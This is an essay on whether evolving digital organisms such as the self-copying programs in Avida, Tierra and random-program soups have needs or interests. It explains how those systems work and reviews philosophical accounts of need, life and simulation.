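# Do evolving digital organisms have needs or an interest in survival?

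## What digital organisms are and what it means to need something

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself with errors and competes with other programs, so that its population evolves by natural selection. Researchers have worked with such programs since around 1990, mostly to run evolution experiments that would take years with bacteria. They describe the programs in biological terms, saying that they have genomes and a metabolism, reproduce, die, and need things. If the programs literally need things, in a full enough sense, then something can be good or bad for a program itself, apart from its value to the people who run it.

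*Monomer Abundance Distribution Patterns as a Universal Biosignature* (Dorn, Nealson and Adami, 2011) describes digital organisms as needing energy. The paper tests a way to detect life whose chemistry isn't known in advance, partly using Avida, a software world where self-copying programs ("avidians") occupy the cells of a grid. In each of 350 runs, the researchers filled 3,600 cells with a hand-written ancestor, let the population evolve for 4,000 generations, and counted which instructions had become common and which rare. They wrote, "In order to replicate, an avidian needs energy in the form of CPU" time, which is the processor's work in running that program. Avidians that perform certain calculations receive more CPU time and copy themselves faster.

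Earlier in the same paper, the three wrote that living organisms make the molecules they need for survival and competition. They used "need" for both the cell and the program, and gave no sign of meaning it differently. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016), another Avida study, puts quotation marks around "energy" but not around "need" in the phrase 'the CPU "energy" avidians need to replicate'. Scientists who write this way are probably not making a philosophical claim. Still, the statement that a program needs something is either true or false, and what would make it true depends on what needing is.

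### Where digital organisms come from

Nils Aall Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian scientist, ran evolution experiments on a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the spring of 1953. His organisms were patterns in a row of numbers, and the numbers copied themselves along the row under fixed rules. He published the work in Italian in 1954, but few people read it. The journal *Artificial Life* published an English translation, *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, in 2026. The translators, Taylor and Bianchi, believe the 1954 paper was the first publication on experiments in computational evolution and artificial life (*A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"*, 2026).

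The programs that biologists use today descend from Core War, a 1984 game in which players write short programs that compete to shut one another down in a shared memory. Programs that copied themselves did best, because destroying one copy left the others running. Steen Rasmussen of Los Alamos National Laboratory noticed this and built Core World, a version that introduced mutation through a copy command that sometimes wrote a random instruction instead of the right one. But according to Ofria and Wilke's *Avida*, the programs soon wrote over each other until no working self-copier remained. The ecologist Thomas Ray got further with Tierra, which prevents programs from writing over each other's memory. Chris Adami, who had been working with Tierra, started Avida in 1993 with Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown.

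Artificial life, the study of life through systems people build in software, hardware or chemistry, took shape as a field in the same years. Christopher Langton, who organised its first workshop in 1987, wanted biology to study "life as it could be" as well as life on Earth. Ray gave the same motive in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, writing that biology has a sample of one because all known life probably belongs to one family tree. Digital organisms were also practical to study because they evolve quickly. Ofria and Wilke estimated that a desktop computer of their day could put 10,000 of them through 20,000 generations in a day, while a similar experiment with bacteria had taken more than ten years.

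### The weak sense: needing something in order to reach an end

Most statements about needs fit the form "x needs y in order to reach E". *Absolute Biological Needs* (McLeod, 2014) quotes and discusses a schema of this kind, which the philosopher Garrett Thomson proposed for all statements about needs. On this reading, the statement means that, in the circumstances, x will not reach E without y. For example, it is true that a car needs petrol in order to run, but nobody who says so supposes that the car has anything at stake.

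Dorn and colleagues' sentence is also true in this weak sense, because an avidian copies itself by executing instructions one after another, and to execute an instruction is to use CPU time. Adami's *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* compares CPU time to the carbon source that feeds bacteria in a dish, and adds that nothing can substitute for CPU time. The avidian's dependence is, if anything, stricter than that of bacteria, which can often live on a different sugar.

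Whether a weak need claim is true depends on E and on the circumstances, and in Avida this can change quickly. The ancestor in Dorn and colleagues' experiment performs none of the calculations that earn extra CPU time, but it still copies itself, so it does not need to calculate in order to replicate. Descendants that have evolved the calculations soon crowd it out, so when it lives among them it needs to calculate in order to leave a lasting lineage.

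Needing something to survive is different from needing it to replicate. By Ofria and Wilke's account, an avidian under the default settings dies only when a newborn program takes its cell. One that received no CPU time would sit in memory, doing nothing, until another program replaced it. Adami calls CPU time the resource "without which no program can survive", but it is more careful to say that a program needs CPU time "in order to replicate". The difference matters to anyone asking whether the program has a stake in its own survival.

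The weak sense is too broad because it puts no limit on E. A car needs water in its fuel line to stall, and an avidian needs a bad mutation in its copying code to become sterile. Both statements are as true as the one about petrol, so the weak sense alone can't distinguish things that have something to lose from things that don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of a Ferrari that "needs" new leather seats, a claim that has no moral force even if it is true.

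### The strong sense: being harmed without it

David Wiggins, whose essay "Claims of Need" shaped the later literature, thought "need" had a second sense in which the purpose is already fixed. In this sense, x needs y if x will be harmed without y. McLeod reports his example of a man who says he needs £200 to buy a suit. Someone can accept that the suit costs £200 and still reply that the man doesn't need the money, because he doesn't need the suit. Naming a further purpose for the suit would not answer this objection. The man has to show that he cannot get on without the suit, or that his life "will be blighted". A child needs food in this sense even if the child refuses to eat.

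Wiggins made the condition more exact, and *To Have a Need* (Colton 2023) reconstructs his version in terms of possible futures. A person needs y if there are realistic futures in which the person comes to no harm, and the person has y in all of those futures.

Colton argues that Wiggins's condition is both too strict and too loose. Suppose someone wakes up in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. A campfire, warm clothes, or a dune buggy to drive to safety would each save them. We would ordinarily say that they need each of these, but none is present in every future in which they avoid harm, so on Wiggins's condition they need none of them. The condition also implies that they need anything that is bound to be true in all futures, even the trivial fact that every animal born a thousand years from now will be identical with itself.

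Colton's repair is to compare how someone's life would go with y and without it. They need y if having it would make their life go better by bringing it, at least for a time, closer to a satisfactory level. He adds a version to cover risk, since people need seat belts even on journeys that would have ended safely without them.

Colton writes only about people, but applied to programs, his version shows that the strong sense requires a scale on which things go better or worse for x. Avida does have a scale, a number called "merit" that it assigns to every program and that sets how fast the program runs. A program with less merit makes fewer copies in the same time, but the number can't settle the dispute over whether making fewer copies is *worse for the program*.

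### Two steps from the weak sense to the strong

The strong form adds two conditions to the weak one. E must be x's own end, and failing to achieve E must be bad for x.

The car fails the first condition, because running is something drivers want of it, and it is the driver who is late when the tank is empty. In Colton's human example, an employee may "need firing", but the firing serves someone else's end, so we would not list it among the employee's needs. The case of an avidian is less clear. Researchers wrote the ancestor to copy itself, so copying might be their end, as running is the driver's. But nobody wrote the evolved descendants, whose code exists because earlier programs with similar code left more copies.

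Having an end of one's own is not enough to pass the second step. A smoker who wants to light a cigarette needs a match, and the end is the smoker's own, but Colton uses this case as an example of a need that carries no weight. People have many goals that are bad for them. The second step raises another problem for digital organisms, because the end that researchers name is replication. It is far from obvious that an animal or a tree is harmed merely by leaving no offspring. So even if replication were an avidian's own end, failing to replicate might not harm it.

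Brian Barry and Antony Flew would reject these steps. They held that every need is a need for some purpose, since one can always ask "What for?", and Barry concluded that only the purposes are of interest. If they are right, there is no strong sense of need, and a child's need for food differs from an avidian's need for CPU time only in the purpose it serves. McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, replies that "What for?" can have an answer that names no purpose. "Brown needs to eat in order to survive" means that Brown cannot survive without eating, which is true whatever Brown or anyone else is aiming at.

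McLeod's answer seems right as far as it goes, but it casts doubt on the first step, which asks whose end E is. He thinks plants have needs in the strong sense although they have no ends of their own. If so, harm is enough to establish a need, and the first step is unnecessary. But it is hard to say what harm to a plant consists in. McLeod holds that being an organism and having biological needs are not really distinct. That may be enough for a maple, but a critic who doubts that an avidian is an organism will not grant it needs on that ground. Anyone who wants to argue from what the program does, rather than from what to call it, has to explain why some outcomes are bad for it, and the usual explanation is that they frustrate its own ends. This is a reason to keep the first step, though it does not prove that every need depends on having ends of one's own.

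### Needs, wants, functions, goals and interests

A want is a state of mind, and a person can want something without needing it or need something without wanting it. McLeod points out that a man may need to eat without feeling hungry. Few people would dispute that an avidian has no wants, but this does not by itself show that it has no needs.

Functions belong primarily to parts. The copying loop in an avidian's code has a function, as a leaf does, but that function doesn't by itself establish what the whole program needs. A goal is a state towards which a thing directs its behaviour, and reaching it may not be good for that thing, as the example of the smoker showed.

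The concept closest to need in the strong sense is interest. A thing's interests are whatever is good for the thing itself, which includes more than what it needs. For example, fertiliser might be good for a tree that would have come to no harm without it. A thing that has no interests also has no needs in the strong sense.

"Interest" is ambiguous. To *take* an interest in something is to care about it, which requires being aware of it. An organism can *have* an interest in something without knowing or caring about it, as long as that thing is good or bad for the organism. The environmental philosophers Paul Taylor and Gary Varner relied on this difference when they defended the moral standing of living things that feel nothing. A sugar maple, for example, takes no interest in acid rain because it isn't aware of anything. Yet the rain strips its leaves and stunts it, and it is natural to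 say that this is bad for the tree, even if nobody ever visits the forest. Elizabeth Anscombe made much the same point about needs in 1958. To say that an organism needs a certain environment is to say that it will not flourish without it. Our wishes determine only whether we do anything about that need.

Peter Singer would deny that the maple has interests, because he holds that only a being that can feel has any. Those who think it does have interests need to explain why the rain is bad for the tree. They cannot say that the tree minds. They also cannot say that people like maples in leaf, because then the loss would be the people's. There are four main explanations, and each could also explain what would make something good or bad for a program.

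A history of selection might be enough to give something needs in the strong sense. A maple has leaves because of what leaves did for its ancestors, and on this view that history gives the tree ends that acid rain can frustrate. Self-maintenance might also be enough, since a maple keeps up the conditions of its own existence and would fall apart if it stopped. A third candidate is self-preserving action, which is behaviour that responds to threats in ways that keep the thing going. The last is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. If nothing short of sentience is enough, the maple has no needs in the strong sense, and its example doesn't help show that an avidian has them.

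## How an evolving program copies itself, competes and dies

What a program and its ancestors have done determines whether selection, self-maintenance or self-preserving action could give it needs. Avida is a good place to start because it is the most widely used software for research in digital evolution, according to *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform*.

### One life cycle in Avida

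An avidian's genome is a list of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying one instruction to another place. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used a version of Avida with 26 possible instructions. The list is circular, so after the last instruction the program returns to the first.

Each avidian has its own virtual processor, a computer chip simulated in software. The processor has three registers, each holding a string of 32 binary digits, and two stacks that store more of these strings. A pointer marks the next instruction to carry out. It usually moves forward one place at a time, but some instructions make it jump, which lets a program repeat a stretch of code.

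The ancestor that Lenski and colleagues wrote was 50 instructions long. Fifteen of those were enough for efficient copying, and the other 35 were blanks that did nothing. To reproduce, an avidian first allocates empty memory for the copy. It then enters a loop, and on each pass it copies one instruction from its genome into that memory and checks whether it has finished. Once the copy is complete, a divide instruction splits it off as a separate program with its own processor. The ancestor executed 189 instructions to do all this. A program with a broken loop leaves no offspring, because Avida never does the copying for it.

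Computers copy so reliably that the designer has to add mistakes for evolution to start, as Ray (1995) pointed out in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*. In Lenski and colleagues' experiment, each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another, and each new genome had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. For a genome of 50 instructions, this gives an average of 0.225 mutations per offspring (50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05), so roughly four in five of the ancestor's offspring were exact copies.

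All 3,600 cells of the grid were full, so every birth caused a death. Avida put the newborn at random into its parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it, replacing the program there. A program could be replaced even if it worked perfectly, and nothing in its code could prevent this. If anything, being good at copying itself shortened a program's life, because a program that reproduces often has more chances to be replaced by its own offspring, and its neighbours are likely to be relatives that also reproduce often.

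Experimenters can also set an age limit in Avida, so that a program dies after executing a certain number of instructions. The limit removes programs that keep running without reproducing. A program does not wear out as it approaches the limit.

### Merit and growth rate

Avida divides processor time among programs in proportion to their merit. Lenski and colleagues measured time in "updates", during each of which the programs executed an average of 30 instructions each. A population of 3,600 programs therefore shared about 108,000 instructions per update, and a program with twice the average merit got about 60 of them. If every program's merit doubled, each would still get the same number of instructions per update.

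Programs raise their merit by performing logic tasks. A program can read in strings of 32 binary digits, process them and output a result, which Avida compares with the correct answers for a list of tasks. Avida multiplies the program's merit by the reward for a task only if all 32 digits are right, and a program can collect each reward once in its life.

Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, performs logic by itself. It compares two strings and returns a 0 wherever both have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. Programs have to build the other tasks out of nands, and the researchers based the rewards on the minimum number of nands each task takes. NOT, which flips every digit of a string, takes one nand and doubles merit. The hardest task, EQU, returns a 1 wherever two strings agree. It takes at least five nands and multiplies merit by 32.

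Because the rewards multiply, a program that performs all nine rewarded tasks has 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times the merit of a program of the same length that performs none. In a population of programs that perform all nine, one that performed none would hardly ever run.

Merit alone does not determine how fast a program multiplies. Its growth rate is its merit divided by its gestation time, which is the number of instructions it executes to make one offspring. Suppose program A has merit 100 and copies itself in 400 steps. Mutant B gains a task that doubles its merit, but the extra code costs 20 more steps. B's growth rate relative to A's is then

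(200 / 420) / (100 / 400) ≈ 1.9.

So B goes through about 19 generations while A goes through ten. Each generation doubles the number of copies, apart from those that newborns overwrite. If A and B start out equally common and overwriting affects both equally, B's descendants will outnumber A's by roughly 500 to 1 by then. This would take longer on an actual grid, because B's offspring land near B and often overwrite one another.

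B would lose its advantage only if the task added 400 steps, because doubling its gestation time would cancel its doubled merit. Selection can therefore favour a program that takes more steps to copy itself. The program doesn't use the result of the calculation to copy itself, and the calculation raises its merit only because the experimenters put that task on the list.

Lenski and colleagues also gave each program processor time in proportion to the length of its genome. This roughly offsets the extra time a longer genome takes to copy. Otherwise, programs could gain a large advantage just by getting shorter.

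### How a complex task evolved

Lenski and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether random mutation and selection could produce a complex feature like EQU from an ancestor with no logic. The shortest EQU program they could write had 19 instructions and could not copy itself. They started 50 populations, each with 3,600 identical ancestors, and ran them for 100,000 updates, or nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's speed. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations.

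In one of these populations, the researchers traced the line of descent from the ancestor to the most common program at the end. It included 344 steps at which an offspring differed genetically from its parent, and EQU appeared at step 111. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. The researchers replaced each instruction in turn with a blank and found that EQU depended on 35 of them. The program also used 22 of those 35 for simpler tasks.

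The mutation one step before EQU appeared destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest tasks, and cut its growth rate by more than half. Only two programs ever had that genome. But when the researchers reversed the mutation in the program that first performed EQU, that program could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation was crucial to the success of their descendants.

Two sets of controls changed the rewards. In 50 further populations, only EQU was rewarded, and it never evolved, even though these populations produced more genotypes on average (21.5 million, against 12.2 million when all the tasks were rewarded). The other controls left one or two of the eight simpler tasks unrewarded, with ten populations for each of the 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% in the original experiment, and the difference was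 not statistically significant. It evolved at least once under each of the 36 combinations. So no particular simpler task was essential, but EQU evolved only when some simpler tasks were rewarded.

Biologists call a mutation beneficial if it raises the growth rate, but such a mutation may not be good for the program. In the EQU experiment, the mutations that first produced EQU usually broke some other task, and many slowed down copying. Lenski and colleagues calculated that 20 of the 23 would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward. The same change to the same program can thus be beneficial or harmful depending on the rewards the experimenters set. Some things could still be good for the program, since what benefits a bacterium also depends on its surroundings. A mutation that makes a bacterium resistant to an antibiotic may only slow its growth where there is no antibiotic.

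### Tierra: no tasks, but parasites

Tierra, the older system, has no rewarded tasks. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions in a memory (the "soup") with room for 60,000. This ancestor could only copy itself. It found the patterns that marked its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, allocated that much memory, copied itself there and divided. It executed 839 instructions to make the first copy and 813 for each later one, because it did not measure itself again.

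Programs in Tierra compete for memory and processor time. They take turns on the processor, and the experimenter decides whether a longer program gets a longer turn. If all turns are the same length, short programs have an advantage because they finish a copy sooner. After about 400,000 executed instructions, the ancestor has some 375 descendants, which fill 80% of the memory. From then on, a part of the software called the "reaper" kills programs to make room.

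The reaper kills the program at the top of a queue, and newborn programs join at the bottom. A program that makes an error can move up a place, and it can move down again by correctly executing either of two difficult instructions. Old programs tend to die first, but a program that makes few errors can last longer. An avidian in Lenski and colleagues' experiment had no such influence over when it died.

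A program that copies itself over and over is an endless loop, Ray explained in 1995, and ordinary computers are too reliable for wear and tear to end it. The designer therefore has to build in a way for programs to die. Tierra uses the reaper, without which "the creatures would live forever", Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, in 1992. That isn't quite true, because Tierra also flips random bits in memory, which would eventually stop any program left there from working.

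Other designers chose different rules. Gray allowed each program six attempts at reproduction. Barton-Davis made the processor more error-prone as a program aged, and killed the program when the error rate reached 100%. Skipper added an instruction that killed any program that executed it. This gave an advantage to programs that carried the instruction and got others to execute it, but didn't execute it themselves.

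When the reaper kills a program in Tierra, it takes away the program's processor and its claim to memory, but the instructions stay in place until something overwrites them. Until then, a dead program can have the same instructions as a living one, but no processor to run them.

Programs in Tierra cannot write over each other's memory, but they can read and execute each other's code, which made parasites possible. One flipped bit in the ancestor can change the marker at the start of its copying code into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lack the copying code. These offspring cannot reproduce on their own. But when one of them calls for the missing code, Tierra searches nearby memory for a matching marker. If there is a complete program within a few hundred instructions, the parasite's processor runs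 that program's copying code and copies the parasite.

The parasite does not directly harm the host, whose own processor runs as before. It harms the host only by competing with it, and because the parasite is shorter, it has an advantage under conditions that favour small programs. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' calls fail and produce errors. These errors move the parasites up the reaper's queue, so they die off and the hosts recover. Ray found that the two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

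Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions later overcame this resistance. Other programs became "hyper-parasites", which exploit parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, and some of the hyper-parasites' descendants could reproduce only next to others of their kind.

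Ray designed none of these strategies. He set no list of rewarded tasks, and whether a piece of code helped a program spread depended largely on which other programs were around. Researchers have since added parasites to Avida too, where the damage is more direct. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a parasite takes part of its host's processor time, leaving the host less time to copy itself.

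### Self-copying programs that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both begin with a hand-written ancestor that copies itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead began with a soup of 131,072 random strings, each 64 bytes long. They treated every string as a program in BFF, a minimal language with ten instructions. In each round, or "epoch", the computer joined the strings into random pairs, ran each pair as one program and split it in two again. Some instructions copy bytes from one place to another, so a run usually changed both strings. There was no task or score, and the number of strings stayed constant.

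In 40% of 1,000 such runs, self-copying strings took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. The researchers wrote this kind of copying as S + F → 2S, where S is the self-copier and F, for "food", is the string it meets. S copies itself over F whatever F contains, so reproducing, eating and killing a neighbour are the same event in this system.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because the strings rewrite themselves and one another. To check whether some strings were self-copiers from the start, they ran 1,000 soups for only 128 epochs, and self-copiers took over in three. When they planted a single hand-written self-copier in each soup, it took over within 128 epochs 22% of the time. If self-copiers had commonly been there from the start, the soups without a planted one would have had far more takeovers. Random mutation was not essential, because takeovers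 were about as frequent without it.

The programming language strongly affected whether self-copiers appeared. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, self-copiers took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with just one instruction, they never appeared. The shortest self-copier the researchers could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but none appeared there either.

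These results weaken the argument that copying is the researchers' goal because they wrote the ancestor to copy itself. Nobody wrote the self-copiers in BFF. The researchers chose a language with copying instructions and were looking for self-copiers, but nobody designed any particular string to copy itself.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added tasks to a soup of this kind. They used 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, written in the machine code of the Z80, a microprocessor they emulated in software. The programs occupied 32 grids, each with its own polynomial to calculate, such as n² + n. A program passed a test if it produced the right answer for three different inputs from 0 to 15. Passing raised its chance of running together with another program, usually a neighbour, from 0.3 to as much as 1.

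Extra processor time in Avida makes a working copy loop run faster, whereas passing the test in the Z80 soup only gives a program more chances to run alongside a partner. A program with no code for copying itself gains nothing from those chances, and however well it calculates, a self-copier will eventually overwrite it.

Copying and calculation still evolved together, but the first successful self-copiers set calculation back. They filled all 32 bytes with pairs of instructions, and each pair moved two bytes into the partner's space. This left no room for calculation, so the number of solved tasks fell as these programs spread. Programs built around a Z80 instruction called LDIR later replaced them. LDIR copies a whole block of memory by itself, so a working self-copier needed only four bytes and the other 28 were free for other code. LDIR programs also took over when there were no tasks,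 because they survive mutations better, but more slowly.

When the researchers disabled LDIR and two related instructions, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. In another control, the system copied the programs, as conventional evolutionary algorithms do, so the programs needed no copying code. These populations solved more of the harder tasks.

As in the EQU experiment, solving simpler tasks helped programs evolve to solve harder ones. Populations that worked on a single task in isolation solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks, even though each population was 32 times the size of a usual grid. The harder tasks became solvable when 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, so that code could spread between grids.

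Cicala and colleagues also penalized programs for the number of steps they used to calculate. A program that passed the test had a probability of 1 − C × k/512 of running with a partner, where k is the average number of steps it took in the test, 512 is the maximum, and C sets the size of the penalty. With C at 0.3, a program that took 100 steps had a probability of 0.94, and one that took all 512 had a probability of 0.7. With C at 0.7, a program that took all 512 steps had a probability of 0.3, no better than one that failed.

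The researchers tried eight values of C, with 100 runs for each. The higher the penalty, the fewer steps programs took, mainly because they evolved to execute a halt instruction as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, some programs halted during the test but not when paired with a partner, where halting early could have prevented them from copying themselves. Whether they halted depended on a register that held the test number during the test and zero otherwise.

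A slow Z80 program is less likely to get its next chance to copy itself, but it loses nothing it already has. Cicala and colleagues call this penalty "metabolic," but it differs from what happens in a cell, where wasting energy leaves less for building and repair.

### What such a program depends on

The programs in all these systems depend on things outside their own code, and their behaviour can affect only some of these things. We cannot tell from this dependence alone whether they need anything in the strong sense.

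- Processor time: as Ray pointed out, nothing in memory changes unless the processor is active. An avidian can increase its share by performing tasks, and a Z80 program can run more often by passing its test. Tierra's hyper-parasites gain the use of other programs' processors. None of them can increase the total amount available.

- Memory: programs obtain space for their offspring by allocating it or by overwriting a neighbour, but they have less control over the space they already occupy. A program in Tierra can delay its removal by avoiding errors. An avidian in the EQU experiment could do nothing to keep its cell, and a BFF program can lose its space whenever its partner's code runs first.

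- Inputs: Avida supplies the strings for the logic tasks, and the experimenters decide which results earn a reward. A program's code determines whether it reads the strings and what it does with them. Copying does not require them, so they matter only to programs that compete through tasks.

- The interpreter: this is the software that reads each instruction and carries it out. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that such programs copy a description of themselves but not the means of producing an organism from it. A bacterium, by contrast, also builds the molecular machinery that reads its genes. None of these programs can build, repair or change its interpreter, and the LDIR programs leave almost all the work of copying to it.

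- Electricity: some physical machine has to run the interpreter, though Ray noted that it makes no difference to the program whether the machine uses silicon chips or vacuum tubes. A program that halts early saves the machine a little work, but nothing it does affects whether the power stays on.

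## Whether the program is a real organism or a model of one

Forecasters can truly say that the storm in their weather model needs warm water to keep going, but the computer contains no actual storm that could run short of it. If an avidian only represents an organism, then "an avidian needs energy" is the same kind of statement, and nothing in the machine has that need. There would then be no point in asking whether selection or self-maintenance gives the program a stake in anything.

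Some simulations produce the thing they simulate. A computer that simulates a chess player really plays chess, because playing chess consists of making moves under rules, whether a person or a program makes them. A simulation of rain produces no rain, because rain has to be made of water. Each biological term that researchers apply to digital organisms could require only a certain kind of process, as chess does, or a particular material, as rain does, and the answer may differ from term to term.

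### The case that digital evolution is real

Ray divided artificial life software into simulations and instantiations. The data in a simulation represent something else, such as a population of mosquitoes. An instantiation is a real case of a process, and its data represent only themselves. He classed Tierra as an instantiation, partly because each of its programs contains the instructions that copy it, so a program's success depends on what it and its neighbours do. In most evolutionary simulations of the time, the simulator selected the survivors by built-in criteria and copied their data.

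The fact that Tierra's data don't stand for mosquitoes or trees doesn't make them organisms, since the patterns in a screensaver don't stand for anything either. But a thing can serve as a model and still be real. Geneticists use fruit flies to learn about other animals, and the flies are alive. *Introduction to digital evolution* similarly points out that nobody calls evolution in plants a simulation of evolution in animals just because the two turn out differently.

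Ray's conception of life required self-replication and open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing things the designer did not plan. He did not use these conditions as a test because he imagined a machine intelligent enough to debate the matter with him as an equal. It would meet neither condition, yet he did not feel he could deny that the process in it was alive. He preferred to ask whether a system has a "genuine" instance of any property peculiar to life. Tierra has genuine evolution, and he thought that whether to call it alive for that reason was a question about words. A biologist does not have to settle that question, but if being an organism and having biological needs are not really distinct, as McLeod holds, then calling Tierra's programs organisms implies that they have biological needs.

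In 1986 Langton wrote that the ultimate goal of artificial life was to build models so lifelike that they would become examples of life. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, credits this statement with starting the debate over strong artificial life, the claim that people can create living things, and not just models of them, in media such as software. Langton's reason was functionalist. He held that a thing is alive because of how its parts are organised and what they do, whatever they are made of. In *Artificial Life*, he compared this with the work of early twentieth-century logicians, who learned to describe a machine's "logical form" separately from its material and found that the form was what made it a machine.

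Rennard describes how Steen Rasmussen, the designer of Core World, argued for the same conclusion. Rasmussen reasoned that life in a computer is possible because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, life is a physical process, and there are criteria that distinguish living things from others. But the same reasoning would imply that real rain is possible in a computer, since a storm is also a physical process and we have criteria for telling wet things from dry ones. The premises show only that a computer can simulate life. To conclude that the simulation would be alive, the argument also needs Langton's assumption that life, unlike rain, is entirely a matter of organisation.

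About ten years after the field's first workshop, Langton conceded in *A New Definition of Artificial Life* that his own case had a gap, since a machine may grow, reproduce and respond to its surroundings without being alive. Inferring life from these functions is like inferring that something is a raven because it is black. He thought a living thing must also have a purpose of its own, and he expected evolution to supply it.

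Robert Pennock, a philosopher on the Avida team, made a narrower claim to the science writer Carl Zimmer in Discover (2005): "Avida is not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it." He argued that the programs replicate, mutate and compete, and that natural selection requires nothing more. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) makes the same argument in terms of inheritance, variation and differences in fitness.

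Pennock's argument seems sound as far as evolution goes because natural selection, like chess, doesn't require a particular material. Whether it occurs depends on what happens in a population. In a spreadsheet that models rabbits, a number may rise from 500 to 600 without a hundred new things coming into existence. When a type of avidian spreads from 500 cells to 600, the memory holds a hundred more sequences of that type, each running separately, and anyone could count them without knowing what the experiment was about.

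Pennock qualified the claim in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007). Every simulation captures some properties of its target and leaves out others, and which ones matter depends on the purpose. He concluded that Avida simulates organic evolution in one sense and is an instance of evolution in another. A run that helps biologists think about how eyes evolved models animal evolution and is also a real case of programs evolving.

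### Why real evolution is not enough

Pennock drew the same conclusion about evolutionary engineering, in which engineers let designs vary and compete. If he is right, a population of antenna designs can really evolve, though nobody thinks a candidate antenna is an organism. Something can therefore take part in real evolution without being alive. In Discover, Pennock claimed only that the programs count as alive if natural selection is central to the definition of life. When asked about metabolism, he answered, "Maybe not quite yet, but getting pretty close."

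Biologists don't agree on what else an organism must have. Rennard discusses Farmer and Belin's eight criteria, which include metabolism, self-reproduction, stability under disturbance and the ability to evolve. All such lists generalise from life on Earth, without explaining why any item belongs on them. Mark Bedau instead proposed a single criterion. He held that a population is alive in the primary sense if it keeps finding new ways to adapt, and that individuals are alive only through their relation to such a population. This would bring Pennock's argument much closer to establishing that there is life in Avida, but that life would belong mainly to the population, whereas Dorn and colleagues described the individual program as needing CPU time.

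Koh and Ling (2013), in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, argue that some digital organisms are alive. Their definition requires a boundary around a definite volume, a program that can change, a source of energy, and the ability to adapt and regenerate. They find that the bacterium *E. coli* meets it, and that computer viruses that infect the first code a computer runs when it starts are about as alive as bacteria. They reach this result by treating the beginning and end of the virus's code as its boundary and its use of electricity and processor cycles as metabolism. An ordinary word processor also has a boundary and a metabolism if the terms are read that loosely. If the definition is read strictly, an avidian fails it because it doesn't enclose a volume. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, had found no convincing case of a living system in software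 and no hard argument against the possibility, and Koh and Ling's definition doesn't change that.

### What and where the organism would be

In *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, the philosopher Olson (1997) thought that people were arguing about whether digital organisms are alive without having settled what such organisms are. If someone points at a shape on a monitor and says it is alive, is the living thing made of matter, and where is it? Olson could think of four answers.

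The answer Olson had heard most often was that the organism is pure information, like a computer program in the sense that a company can own the copyright to it. This would explain how the same organism could run on different machines. But pure information cannot change. If someone corrupts a copy of a program, only the copy changes, not the program the company owns. Living things grow and die, so Olson thought that calling a program alive was like calling the species *Elephas maximus* alive, as opposed to individual elephants. He also pointed out that elephants embody patterns of information. If such patterns were alive, there would be an informational elephant in addition to each physical one. By the same reasoning, any informational organism in a computer ought to have a physical counterpart.

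That counterpart might be a piece of the hardware. An advantage of this answer is that hardware can act on its surroundings. The individual atoms in a bacterium are lifeless, but its metabolism unites them into a living thing. Perhaps a complex enough electronic process could do the same for metal and silicon. The result would be a strange, spidery creature that could move only by taking in more of the hardware or letting some go, and that would leave a wiry corpse when the program stopped. Olson still considered this the most defensible of the four answers.

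The organism might instead be an electrical process. This answer seems to assume less, since nobody doubts that running a program produces such processes. But an elephant's metabolism is also a process, and at least as complex as anything in a computer. Olson argued that if complex processes can be organisms, then the metabolism is alive as well as the animal, and there are two elephants where we thought there was one. A metabolism also needs an animal to occur in, so a living process in a computer would need living hardware. This objection assumes that an elephant and its life process are different things, so it won't persuade someone who thinks that all organisms are processes and therefore counts only one elephant.

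Finally, the program might inhabit a separate world. Rasmussen wrote that an artificial organism must perceive a reality as real for it as ours is for us. This would explain why a digital organism can't bite anyone, and why the laws in the computer can differ from the laws of physics. Olson replied that if writing a program creates a world, then Tolkien may have created a planet with real goblins by writing *The Hobbit*. A program generates much more detail than a novel, but adding detail to a description doesn't make the thing described exist.

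Olson concluded that neither information nor processes in a computer could be alive unless some of the hardware was alive too, and that the programmers had not thought carefully about what they were claiming to create. He did not claim to have shown that computer-generated life is absurd.

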